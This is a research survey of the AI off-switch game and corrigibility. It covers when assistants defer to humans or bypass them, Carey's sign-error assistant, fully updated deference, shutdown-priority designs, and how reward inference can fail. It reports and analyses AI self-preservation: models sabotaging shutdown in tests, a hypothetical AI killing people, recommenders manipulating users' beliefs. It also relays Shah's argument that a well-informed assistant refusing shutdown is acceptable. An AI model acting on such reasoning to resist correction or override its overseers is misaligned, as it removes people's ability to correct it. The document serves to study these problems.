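In the original game, the assistant's belief about U is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the assistant form this belief from the human's choices, such as comparisons between risottos with different amounts of butter. They objected that Wängberg and colleagues had left this learning out and had modelled a human who errs as someone trying to minimise their own utility. The second objection does not affect the numbers above, because with only two options the wrong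 choice is also the worst one.

Benavoli and colleagues obtained the same conditions for waiting as the 2016 paper, then ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never waited, even though the estimate was rough, while assistants that also tracked the uncertainty in that estimate sometimes did. The best-estimate assistant represented an ordinary neural network, and they conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their uncertainty.

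They also added a penalty for each message the human has to send. An assistant that is certain then never waits, even for a rational human, and an uncertain one waits only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. In the numerical example with a rational human, an assistant that is 95% sure gains only 0.4 points by waiting, so a penalty of 0.5 points is enough to make it act without waiting.

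*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) likewise traced the result to the assumptions that feedback is free, the human is rational and the game is played only once. It showed that small changes to these assumptions can produce assistants that resist shutdown. It also suggested that near-full deference may still protect people against the worst outcomes. The example with −1,000 supports this suggestion, provided that the assistant recognises the disaster as a real possibility.

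Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out a further limit of their model: it assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the assistant had another source, it might do best to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When the assistant knows something the human does not

Even a perfectly rational human may lack a fact the assistant has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the human and the assistant private information and found that the assistant can then have reason to bypass a rational human.

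In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant has code written for one of the two systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

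If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve when the system is new and refuse when it is old, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the human's policy stays the same and the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the human reduces the payoff little when the code is old, because the worst that can happen is a harmless failure.

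Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always waiting. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, some optimal pair has it never waiting. It would be natural to expect a steady trend between these extremes, with the assistant deferring more as the human learns more. A second version of the example shows that this is wrong. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again with all combinations equally likely:

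| Human's system | Code of type A | Code of type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is then for the assistant always to wait for approval and for the human to approve only version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the full number, always waiting gives an average of 7/6, but the assistant can raise this to 4/3 by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. The human can then infer from a request for approval that the code is type B, and so refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1. Giving the human more information has made it worthwhile for the assistant to ask less often.

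Giving the assistant less information, or letting it communicate, can also make it defer less. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. But if it has a limited set of messages, adding one more can take it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can reduce deference even when the human ignores what the assistant's requests imply.

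When these assistants bypass the human, the human's average payoff in the game is higher. Garber and colleagues argue that this is still worrying, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside examples built for a proof.

### Whether uncertainty guarantees deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. Good proved that if learning is free, a decision-maker never expects to do worse by learning something before choosing. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a real assistant might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem, and might refuse to defer even if it did.

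Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers may instead want an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that works with ranges of probabilities when there is too little evidence for exact ones. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to receive free information. The first kind does so because it gives extra weight to the risk that evidence will mislead it.

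Exact updating by Bayes' rule is also NP-hard in general, so a real machine would probably have to approximate it. Neth adds that a sufficiently advanced machine would recognise that its own updating could go wrong. If it gives this any probability, it does best to refuse information in some situations. This is enough to rule out a guarantee, although it doesn't show how common those situations are. A designer could avoid the problem of unusual decision rules by building a machine that maximises expected utility. Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and may want assistants that are too.

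Neth's second argument applies even if all of Good's conditions hold. Rob, an assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her, she lies, or she deceives herself. Asking and following her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

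The calculation is the same as for a human who errs, but Neth also concludes from it that learning what Alice says is different from doing what she says. With ε at 2%, the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after Alice has refused it, because her refusal may well be misleading. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would lose nothing by listening, as Good's theorem requires, but it would book the hotel either way.

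This matters because the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. Once answers can mislead, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, and Neth suggests that the right prior may be just as hard to write down. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that gave a serious probability to people hating this would ask first, because the possible loss is so large, but one whose prior almost ruled out that reaction might go ahead.

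Neth concludes that the programme faces a dilemma. Interesting proofs require strong assumptions, which may hold only for machines that nobody can build, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more machines. The calculations with human error support this conclusion about guarantees, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that uncertainty makes an assistant defer more often than it otherwise would.

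### Incentives and trained systems

All these theorems describe the best behaviour for an assistant that already maximises the human's expected utility, given an explicit belief about what that utility is. They do not address whether any training method produces such an assistant. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Garber and colleagues note that their results apply to any learning algorithm that finds the optimal policies, but that an algorithm that fails to find them may behave differently.

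Tests of language models therefore have little bearing on whether the theorems are sound. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model works through a series of tasks and learns that starting the next one will trigger its shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over what a user writes. The experiments show that resistance to shutdown is a real problem, but they don't test the proposed solution, because nobody had built these models to be uncertain about a human's reward and to treat shutdown as evidence about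 it.

Some later work does not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. Benavoli and colleagues treat obeying a shutdown instruction as a separate requirement with absolute priority over the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the assistant's objective into five ranked parts, including deference, keeping the off switch usable, and the task itself, whose reward is bounded. It proves that this ranking makes an assistant corrigible in the one-round partially observable game. This corrigibility is stronger than the deference in the original off-switch game, where the assistant accepts shutdown only because it expects the human's decision to be better than its own.

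## Counterexamples in which the assistant stops deferring

The idea of corrigibility predates the assistance game. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used the word for an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They also considered making a machine uncertain about its goal, and concluded that this was unlikely to be enough. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later made the same objection to assistance games.

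### What a corrigible system has to do

Soares and colleagues set out four requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

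"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) proposes five conditions for the utility function of a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, ensure that any machines it builds also obey the button, and otherwise carry out its task.

A bonus for shutting down does not give a machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 10 from its task if nobody presses the shutdown button. If the bonus is 4, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If the bonus is 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a bonus of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the machine is then indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

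Uncertainty about the goal fails for a different reason. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces it. They expect to correct the machine, if necessary, by saying they are dissatisfied. But the machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It learns from people only about what produces satisfaction, and the programmers' mistake was in how they posed that question.

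An assistance game is less exposed to this mistake, because the assistant pursues whatever the human wants, not a stand-in such as satisfaction. Its designers still have to specify which rewards are possible and what human behaviour reveals about them. If they get that wrong, the assistant will misread their attempts to correct it.

### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's objection, known as fully updated deference, accepts the off-switch game's reasoning that an uncertain assistant values the human's decision because of what it reveals about the reward. But the assistant can get the same information in other ways, and eventually it will have all there is.

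Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an assistant with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The assistant drops the first theory and considers the other two equally likely.

Suppose full success under the correct theory is worth 100, and the wrong product is worth nothing. Making only red paperclips is then worth 50 on average, as is making only yellow staples or half of each. Suppose also that if the assistant lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want for themselves, and the assistant expects this to be worth 60 whichever theory is correct. It then does better to accept shutdown, as CHAI hopes. With thousands of theories instead of two, any single guess would be worth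 much less, and the case for shutdown would look even stronger.

However, the assistant can also refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two theories is right, and then act on it. This is worth nearly 100, more than accepting shutdown. In Alexander's version, the assistant asks people for their favourite colour, then kills them all to make paperclips in that colour.

The value of asking also falls as the assistant learns. In the hotel example from Neth, asking added only half a point, because the assistant was already 90% sure that Alice would like the booking. If the possible values had ranged from −40 to 60, asking would have added 8 points. Once the range contains no negative values, asking adds nothing, and the assistant will go ahead without asking if there is even a small penalty for doing so.

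The assistant can stop deferring without becoming certain. It may still have doubts that no available evidence would settle. It then maximises the average over the remaining candidate objectives, which Russell concedes amounts to a fixed objective. A capable assistant can also anticipate this point. If it expects to know enough later to do very well by its own estimate, it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has finished learning, because accepting shutdown would mean giving up that future.

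If a designer tried to block this argument by making the assistant believe that it cannot learn the reward by watching people, the assistant would have little reason to defer to them. It accepted shutdown because it expected people's choices to serve the true reward, and if their choices do so, it can learn the reward from them and then act for itself.

Yudkowsky concludes that an uncertain assistant is no more corrigible than a machine whose fixed objective is the one the assistant would infer after seeing all the evidence. Uncertainty therefore doesn't make the assistant corrigible when designers don't know how to ensure that it would infer the right objective, which is the only case in which they need corrigibility.

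### A sign error that defeats the off switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes small games in which a programming error makes the assistant stop deferring to the human. In the main example, an assistant chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The human's reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky option is worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the assistant's reward function gives 2 + 52θ. The assistant does not know this can happen.

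| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky option, faulty assistant's value | 2 | 54 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

A correctly programmed assistant needs the human's advice, because the risky option is slightly better than the safe one if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. The faulty assistant is just as uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky option is better either way, so it takes that option whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

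If the human can also use an off switch partway along the risky path, the faulty assistant ignores an order to shut down, because it expects to earn at least 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. It also learns nothing from the order. It assumes that the human usually gives the best instruction and occasionally picks one at random. Since continuing looks best to it for both values of θ, it attributes the order to a random pick, which is equally likely in either case. In off-switch game terms, it assigns zero probability to the action being harmful, so the human's veto has no value to it.

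Carey then tried hard-coding the assistant to obey shutdown orders. This works in the simple game, where the human can recommend the safe option and switch the assistant off if it takes the risky path anyway. The payoff is 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if another route bypasses the off switch, a faulty assistant will take it, and the average becomes negative again.

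Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes even the correctly programmed assistant shut down, so the human gets no benefit from having it. Carey also tried a reward exactly equal to what the assistant would have expected from continuing. The assistant then avoids the switch if doing so raises its reward even slightly, for instance because it can reuse the switch's parts, and remains where it can be switched off if avoiding the switch would slightly lower its reward.

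The test that Carey found most relevant to such errors comes from Milli and colleagues. Their assistant obeys for a while and checks whether its model can account for the human's orders. Carey described an assistant that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the human orders the good action, the assistant's prediction appears right, so it passes the test perfectly. Once it starts acting for itself, it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down again.

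Carey chose the payoffs and the error rate to make his point, so these games show what can go wrong but not how often it will. He explained that the earlier theorems are true but do not apply here, because they require the assistant to hold the correct belief about θ given the evidence. He asked for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. It would have to work even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes, and the system would have to have no incentive to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accepted the point that badly specified uncertainty about reward can leave a system incorrigible.

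An assistant can fail to respond to correction even without a bug. In the block-stacking game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, an assistant that expected the human to act as if alone, and gave shape A a 20% chance, built shape B whatever the human did. The same happens whenever the assistant's starting probability b for shape A is below one third, because the human's most helpful move raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b), still below one half. Assuming a more rational human does not raise this limit, because a perfectly rational human who wanted B might have made the same move.

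### Confident and right, or confident and wrong

The objection to an assistant that has stopped deferring has force only if the assistant is wrong about what people want. If it is right, it does what the human would choose on reflection and overrides the human only when the human is making a mistake. Alexander calls such a machine a "sovereign", one so good that people never need to stop it, and contrasts it with a corrigible machine, which people can stop and fix when it goes wrong.

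Rohin Shah, who led the 2020 comparison of assistance with reward learning, accepts that a fully informed assistant would not let people turn it off and thinks this is fine. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, they don't serve it best by killing themselves. He is also not worried that the assistant ends up maximising a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to write them down wrongly, whereas a well-specified assistant would take great care to get the reward right. For an assistant with a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them to learn a single fact about the reward would be worthwhile if this had a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

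Shah's defence applies to an assistant with exactly the right set of possible rewards and model of the human, and he says nobody knows how to specify these. He therefore treats the assistance game as a mathematical statement of what people want from a machine, not as a plan for building one. He also accepts that the margin for error might be narrow, since a slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward and then to catastrophe. He isn't sure it would, because people provide an enormous amount of evidence that they don't want to be murdered.

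The toddler comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because other adults can check whether parents are acting in a child's interest and step in if they aren't. People facing a machine that refuses to shut down would have to judge whether it knows better than they do or has misunderstood them, and a confident assistant behaves the same way in both cases.

Russell defends a stronger position in an exchange included in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He says the assistant should start with a weak prior, one that spreads probability widely, and narrow it gradually while acting cautiously and asking permission. He adds that it should never become certain of something false. He thinks the paperclip story depends on an absurd prior that assigns zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe filled with one of three kinds of office supplies.

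Carey's example supports Russell here, because a little doubt about the sign of the reward function would be enough to restore the faulty assistant's deference. Suppose the assistant gave a 1% probability to the sign being wrong, and assumed that the human recommends the wrong option half a percent of the time. A single recommendation of the safe option would raise that 1% to about 50%. The assistant would then estimate the risky option's value at about −11, so it would follow the advice.

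Russell makes two further replies. The first is that even if the prior excludes the true reward, it may include one close enough that people still get 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. The second is that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the assistant should propose it and let the human refuse, as with any other action. The exception is when observing is certain to be harmless, because then nobody has reason to object.

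Yudkowsky answers that, under any rule people currently know how to write down, an assistant that has gathered all the evidence it considers worth having will arrive at an average reward far from human values. In his view, maximising that average would destroy everything people care about. Even the right rule, he argues, would produce a good sovereign but not a corrigible machine. If its designers had left out one line of code, it would not let them add it.

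Russell and Alexander measure error differently when they discuss a reward that is nearly right. Russell's 0.1% is the share of value that people lose. Alexander, explaining MIRI's side, is considering a reward function that differs from the true one by 0.1%, and even a small difference can cause a large loss when a powerful machine maximises the function. King Midas, for example, left only a few things out of his wish. Russell's reply therefore assumes the point in dispute, that the error does little harm.

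His reply about observing also depends on the assistant's model. If that model is correct and the assistant is about to learn what people want and do it well, a rational human would have no reason to press the switch. If someone presses it anyway, either that person has made a mistake or the model is wrong. An assistant that gives some probability to its model being wrong can treat the press as a warning, but one that gives it no probability has to conclude that the person made a mistake, however often people press.

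Alexander doesn't pick a winner between Russell and Yudkowsky. He thinks Russell is right unless the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky is right. The broadest form of the objection, that an uncertain assistant must eventually resist correction and harm people by doing so, fails because an assistant whose prior includes the truth and whose model of humans is sound may stop deferring without harming anyone.

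A narrower objection survives, which is that the assistant's willingness to stop protects people only against mistakes that its own model allows for. Russell can answer the sign error by adding it to the list of possibilities, but he cannot do the same for Carey's assistant that records two different actions as one, because the assistant's model cannot represent that error. Carey adds that reasoning about every possible world and every possible reward is computationally infeasible, so designers will have to approximate, and each approximation can leave something out. An off switch is most useful against mistakes that nobody anticipated. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky estimates how often a broad, carefully built prior would miss something that matters.

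### Putting the shutdown command first

Other researchers have stopped trying to derive obedience from uncertainty about reward alone. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a more "universally neutral" target than a full specification of human values, but it is hard to make an agent corrigible without making it useless. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that an agent meeting a few conditions that look harmless will often prevent or cause the pressing of its own shutdown button, even when it must sacrifice something to do so. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have a preference about whether someone presses the button, and will act on that preference.

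In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues tried to repair the assistance game with two changes to how it represents preferences. They first allowed preferences to be incomplete, meaning that a person may find neither of two options better without being indifferent between them. For example, an employee deciding on a refund may care about both the company's money and its returns policy, but have no fixed way to trade one off against the other. If the employee has to pick a winner every time to produce the assistant's training data, they may weigh the two concerns differently from one day to the next. Their choices then look like random errors even though they have made no mistakes.

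An assistant that is certain of the reward has no reason to defer to a person who seems to make errors. Letting the person answer that the options are incomparable removes the false appearance of error. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, if the person is rational, neither acting nor doing nothing then beats deferring outright.

Allowing incomplete preferences removes one common source of misspecification, the assumption that each person has a single scale of value, but the proof does not answer Yudkowsky's objection. In the same theorem, if the human makes errors and the assistant has no uncertainty left after learning, another option is always better than deferring, so the assistant stops deferring.

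The second change deals with shutdown directly. It treats each option as a pair of choices, whether the machine shuts down and what it does about its task. If preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, the utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. If the shutdown term is fixed, the machine always favours being off or always favours being on, so it will sometimes cause a shutdown nobody ordered or block one that was ordered. The shutdown term therefore has to depend on the instruction, so that it adds a bonus γ to the utility when the machine obeys.

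No finite bonus γ for not resisting shutdown is always large enough. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and γ is 25. The machine will accept shutdown if resisting would let it finish two tasks worth 20 in total, but not if it could finish three worth 30. An infinite γ doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 10, so the machine would have no reason to prefer a task worth 10 to one worth 3.

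Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank the two terms lexicographically. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so it can still choose the better of two equally compliant ways to do its task. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", which means that no number of small gains on the task can justify ignoring an order to stop.

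This answers part of Carey's complaint. An assistant with a sign error in its task reward would still obey the order, because the faulty number never enters the comparison. But the designers have to build the ranking in. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a machine could easily fail to learn it from preference data. If the dataset omits the instruction, the machine would learn only whether people more often wanted shutdown or not. They also warn against extending absolute priorities to vaguer commands. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

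In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human's instruction is settled before the machine acts, so the machine cannot talk the human out of giving the order, or arrange to be somewhere the order won't reach it, as Carey's hard-coded assistant did. Soares and colleagues' second requirement rules out such manipulation, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that a machine planning ahead might accept a loss now to gain control of the button later. They do not offer a definitive solution, and they leave open how to implement the ranking in a real system.

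## What follows when people have no fixed, known reward

Russell replied to the sign error that designers should start from a broader prior, but no prior over reward functions is broad enough if the person has no single reward function to find. The 2016 definition assumes one human with a fixed reward function that they know from the start. Researchers, including several of the game's inventors, have since dropped these assumptions one at a time.

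### People who are still learning what they like

Someone setting up a new desk may try several arrangements before they know which one suits them. A machine that treats each arrangement as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this by adapting a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms without knowing their average payouts. In the paper's version, the human suggests an arm, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and the human sees the payout. The assistant sees only the human's suggestions. The pair tries to minimise regret, which is the total it loses by not pulling the best arm every time.

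A human who already knows the payouts is easy to help, even if they often suggest the wrong arm. As long as they suggest the best arm more often than any other, the assistant can pull whichever arm they have suggested most. Expected total regret then stays finite, however long the game lasts.

With a human who is still learning, the same policy can do badly indefinitely. Suppose a familiar arm always pays 0.45, while a new arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The human considers every success rate for the new arm equally likely, so they expect 0.5 from it and suggest it first. If it pays nothing, which happens one time in five, their estimate drops to a third and they suggest the familiar arm. Each arm now has one suggestion. If the assistant breaks the tie in favour of the latest one, it pulls the familiar arm. The human then learns nothing more about the new arm and keeps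 suggesting the familiar one, and the assistant counts each repetition as further evidence of a preference. For the rest of the game, the pair earns an average of 0.35 less per round than it would from the new arm.

A person alone could make the same mistake, but an assistant that knew they were learning could correct it by occasionally trying the new arm again. Chan and colleagues proved that if the assistant makes these experiments increasingly rare, the average regret per round falls to zero. The proof requires only that the human suggest the arm that has given the best rewards so far more often than any other.

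They also trained neural networks to assist simulated humans over 50 rounds with four arms, each paying 1 or 0. The table shows how the total reward differed from what the simulated humans earned playing alone.

| How the human learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the human already knows the payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
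| Keeps an arm that just paid, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well (a model of human play) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plays almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five strategies, an assistant that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistant. Even an assistant with the right model slightly hurt the almost optimal player, because training made the assistant only approximately optimal.

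The second strategy, "win-stay-lose-shift", gained the most from assistance. It works poorly alone because the human abandons even the best arm after a single failure. But the human repeats a suggestion after a reward and switches after a failure, so the assistant can infer the result of every pull. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can then do as well as an ideal player who sees the rewards directly. In the experiments, the strategy's regret with the assistant was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. As in the paperclip game, the human who acts best alone isn't the best partner. The advantage shrinks if the human's own choices take effect, because switching away from a good arm then loses reward.

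An assistant also changes how real people explore. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent slightly better than its human partner could greatly improve the person's performance, but one that was only as good could make it much worse.

Dropping the assumption that people know their own reward adds a lot of computation, because the assistant has to track what the human currently believes as well as how much reward each arm gives. A human who only counts successes and failures on four arms can reach about 1.9 billion different tallies within 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues therefore used approximate training, and they trained each assistant for one fixed learning strategy, not for a human who adapts to the assistant. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the model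 towards risk-averse people, but only by making the variance of each arm directly observable. Chan later judged the insight to be of limited use because explicit models of human learning are hard to build.

### People whose preferences change, or can be changed

In the bandit problem, the arms' payouts stay the same while the human discovers them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function itself change, partly in response to what the machine does. Russell and Dragan co-wrote the paper.

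In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and a believer rates each further one at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0 and the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Over ten steps, leaving him alone totals 0 and converting him totals −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Conversion breaks even over two steps and is the best plan over any longer period. The system is right about Bob's preferences throughout, but it caused the preferences that it satisfies after the first step.

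Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences. If the person's average long-run reward can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have nearly this objective.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would also hold people to preferences they had outgrown. If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and converts him back if he changes his mind. This objective may also lead the system to change a person's initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition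 talks him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards. The original assistance game resembles this objective because θ is drawn at random at the start and then stays fixed.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a fault in each. A system that goes by the person's final preferences is free to shape them. One that looks only a single step ahead will still choose clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later. Designers could declare one set of preferences correct, but they would have to choose which. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case means the system can do nothing.

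The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. The same numbers could describe someone who hates running until a coach gets them into the habit, and most people would approve of the coach. So the designers still have to decide which θ the assistant should serve, even if they add changeable preferences to the model. If they know how preferences change, the assistant can track the current θ much as it tracks the rest of the hidden state. Carroll and colleagues assumed that knowledge throughout, but a real assistant would also have to learn how preferences change.

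They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of how to treat someone who changes over time. That is a fair point about everyday help, but "provably beneficial" is a stricter standard than "acceptable". A proof would require choosing an objective, and they found no neat way to make that choice.

### People whose behaviour does not reveal what they want

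Chan and colleagues could tell their assistants how the simulated humans learned. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an assistant could work such things out by watching a person. They described a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The assistant sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to recover both R and p.

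Behaviour alone can't separate them. Suppose someone drinks coffee late every evening and then sleeps badly. All of these accounts fit:

- They are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do. R is 1 for whatever action they take and 0 for any other.
- They want the opposite of what they do, and always choose the worst action available.
- They want nothing. The planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

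More observation doesn't help, because each account can be built to fit everything the person would do in every situation. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without further assumptions, whatever the assistant does, the person might have a reward function under which the assistant's loss is at least half the maximum possible.

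The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They showed that in any reasonable programming language the three odd accounts are about as short as an explanation can be. Any account of the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and given that information, each of the three needs only a few more lines of code. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a sensible account from its exact opposite.

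A sensible account might be that the person likes coffee, values sleep more and underestimates how tired they will be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such accounts are longer. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and people disagree about what is rational.

They conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. An assistance game already contains such assumptions in its human model, so the proof does not refute the game, but it does mean that the assistant can't get the human model from observation alone. Asking people doesn't help much either, since their answers are more behaviour to interpret, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

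In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how accurate the human model has to be. They showed that small biases in the model, if chosen to do the most damage, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also found that, under conditions they considered reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

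Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that one of these conditions is opaque and that Hong and colleagues' distance measure can count two reward functions as close even when they rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank policies, they proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

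This can happen through the discount factor γ. If every state s is given a number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′, the discounted additions cancel over a whole sequence of moves, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. The additions therefore don't affect how a person behaves, and the assistant can't detect them.

Now suppose the person's discount factor is 0.95 but the assistant assumes 0.94. A reward function with the extra term 0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s) explains the behaviour as well, in the assistant's model, as one without it. But at the person's real discount factor the additions no longer cancel, and each arrival in s′ leaves over

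(0.94 − 0.95) · Φ(s′)

If Φ is −1,000 for a flooded counter and 0 everywhere else, this adds a spurious bonus of 10 for each arrival in the flooded state. The coffee machine's original reward function gave −5 for a flood and 1 for a cup of coffee, so with the bonus a flood is worth 5, more than a cup of coffee.

A wrong value of β, the person's reliability, is harmless by comparison. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that, with unlimited data, this error doesn't change the ranking of policies. An assistant that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones.

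The flood is a worst case, since a sensible prior would give almost no weight to a Φ of −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidate rewards may avoid the problem, as long as it still contains the true reward. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show how large the errors usually are.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated inferring rewards from the behaviour of biased people. When the inference used the correct model of a person's bias, some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality regardless, this made inference worse by far more than any difference between the biases. In one grid world, a short-sighted human walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implied that the nearby reward was worth almost as much. Irrationality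 therefore doesn't necessarily make people hard to help, but an assistant can go badly wrong if it misunderstands how they are irrational.

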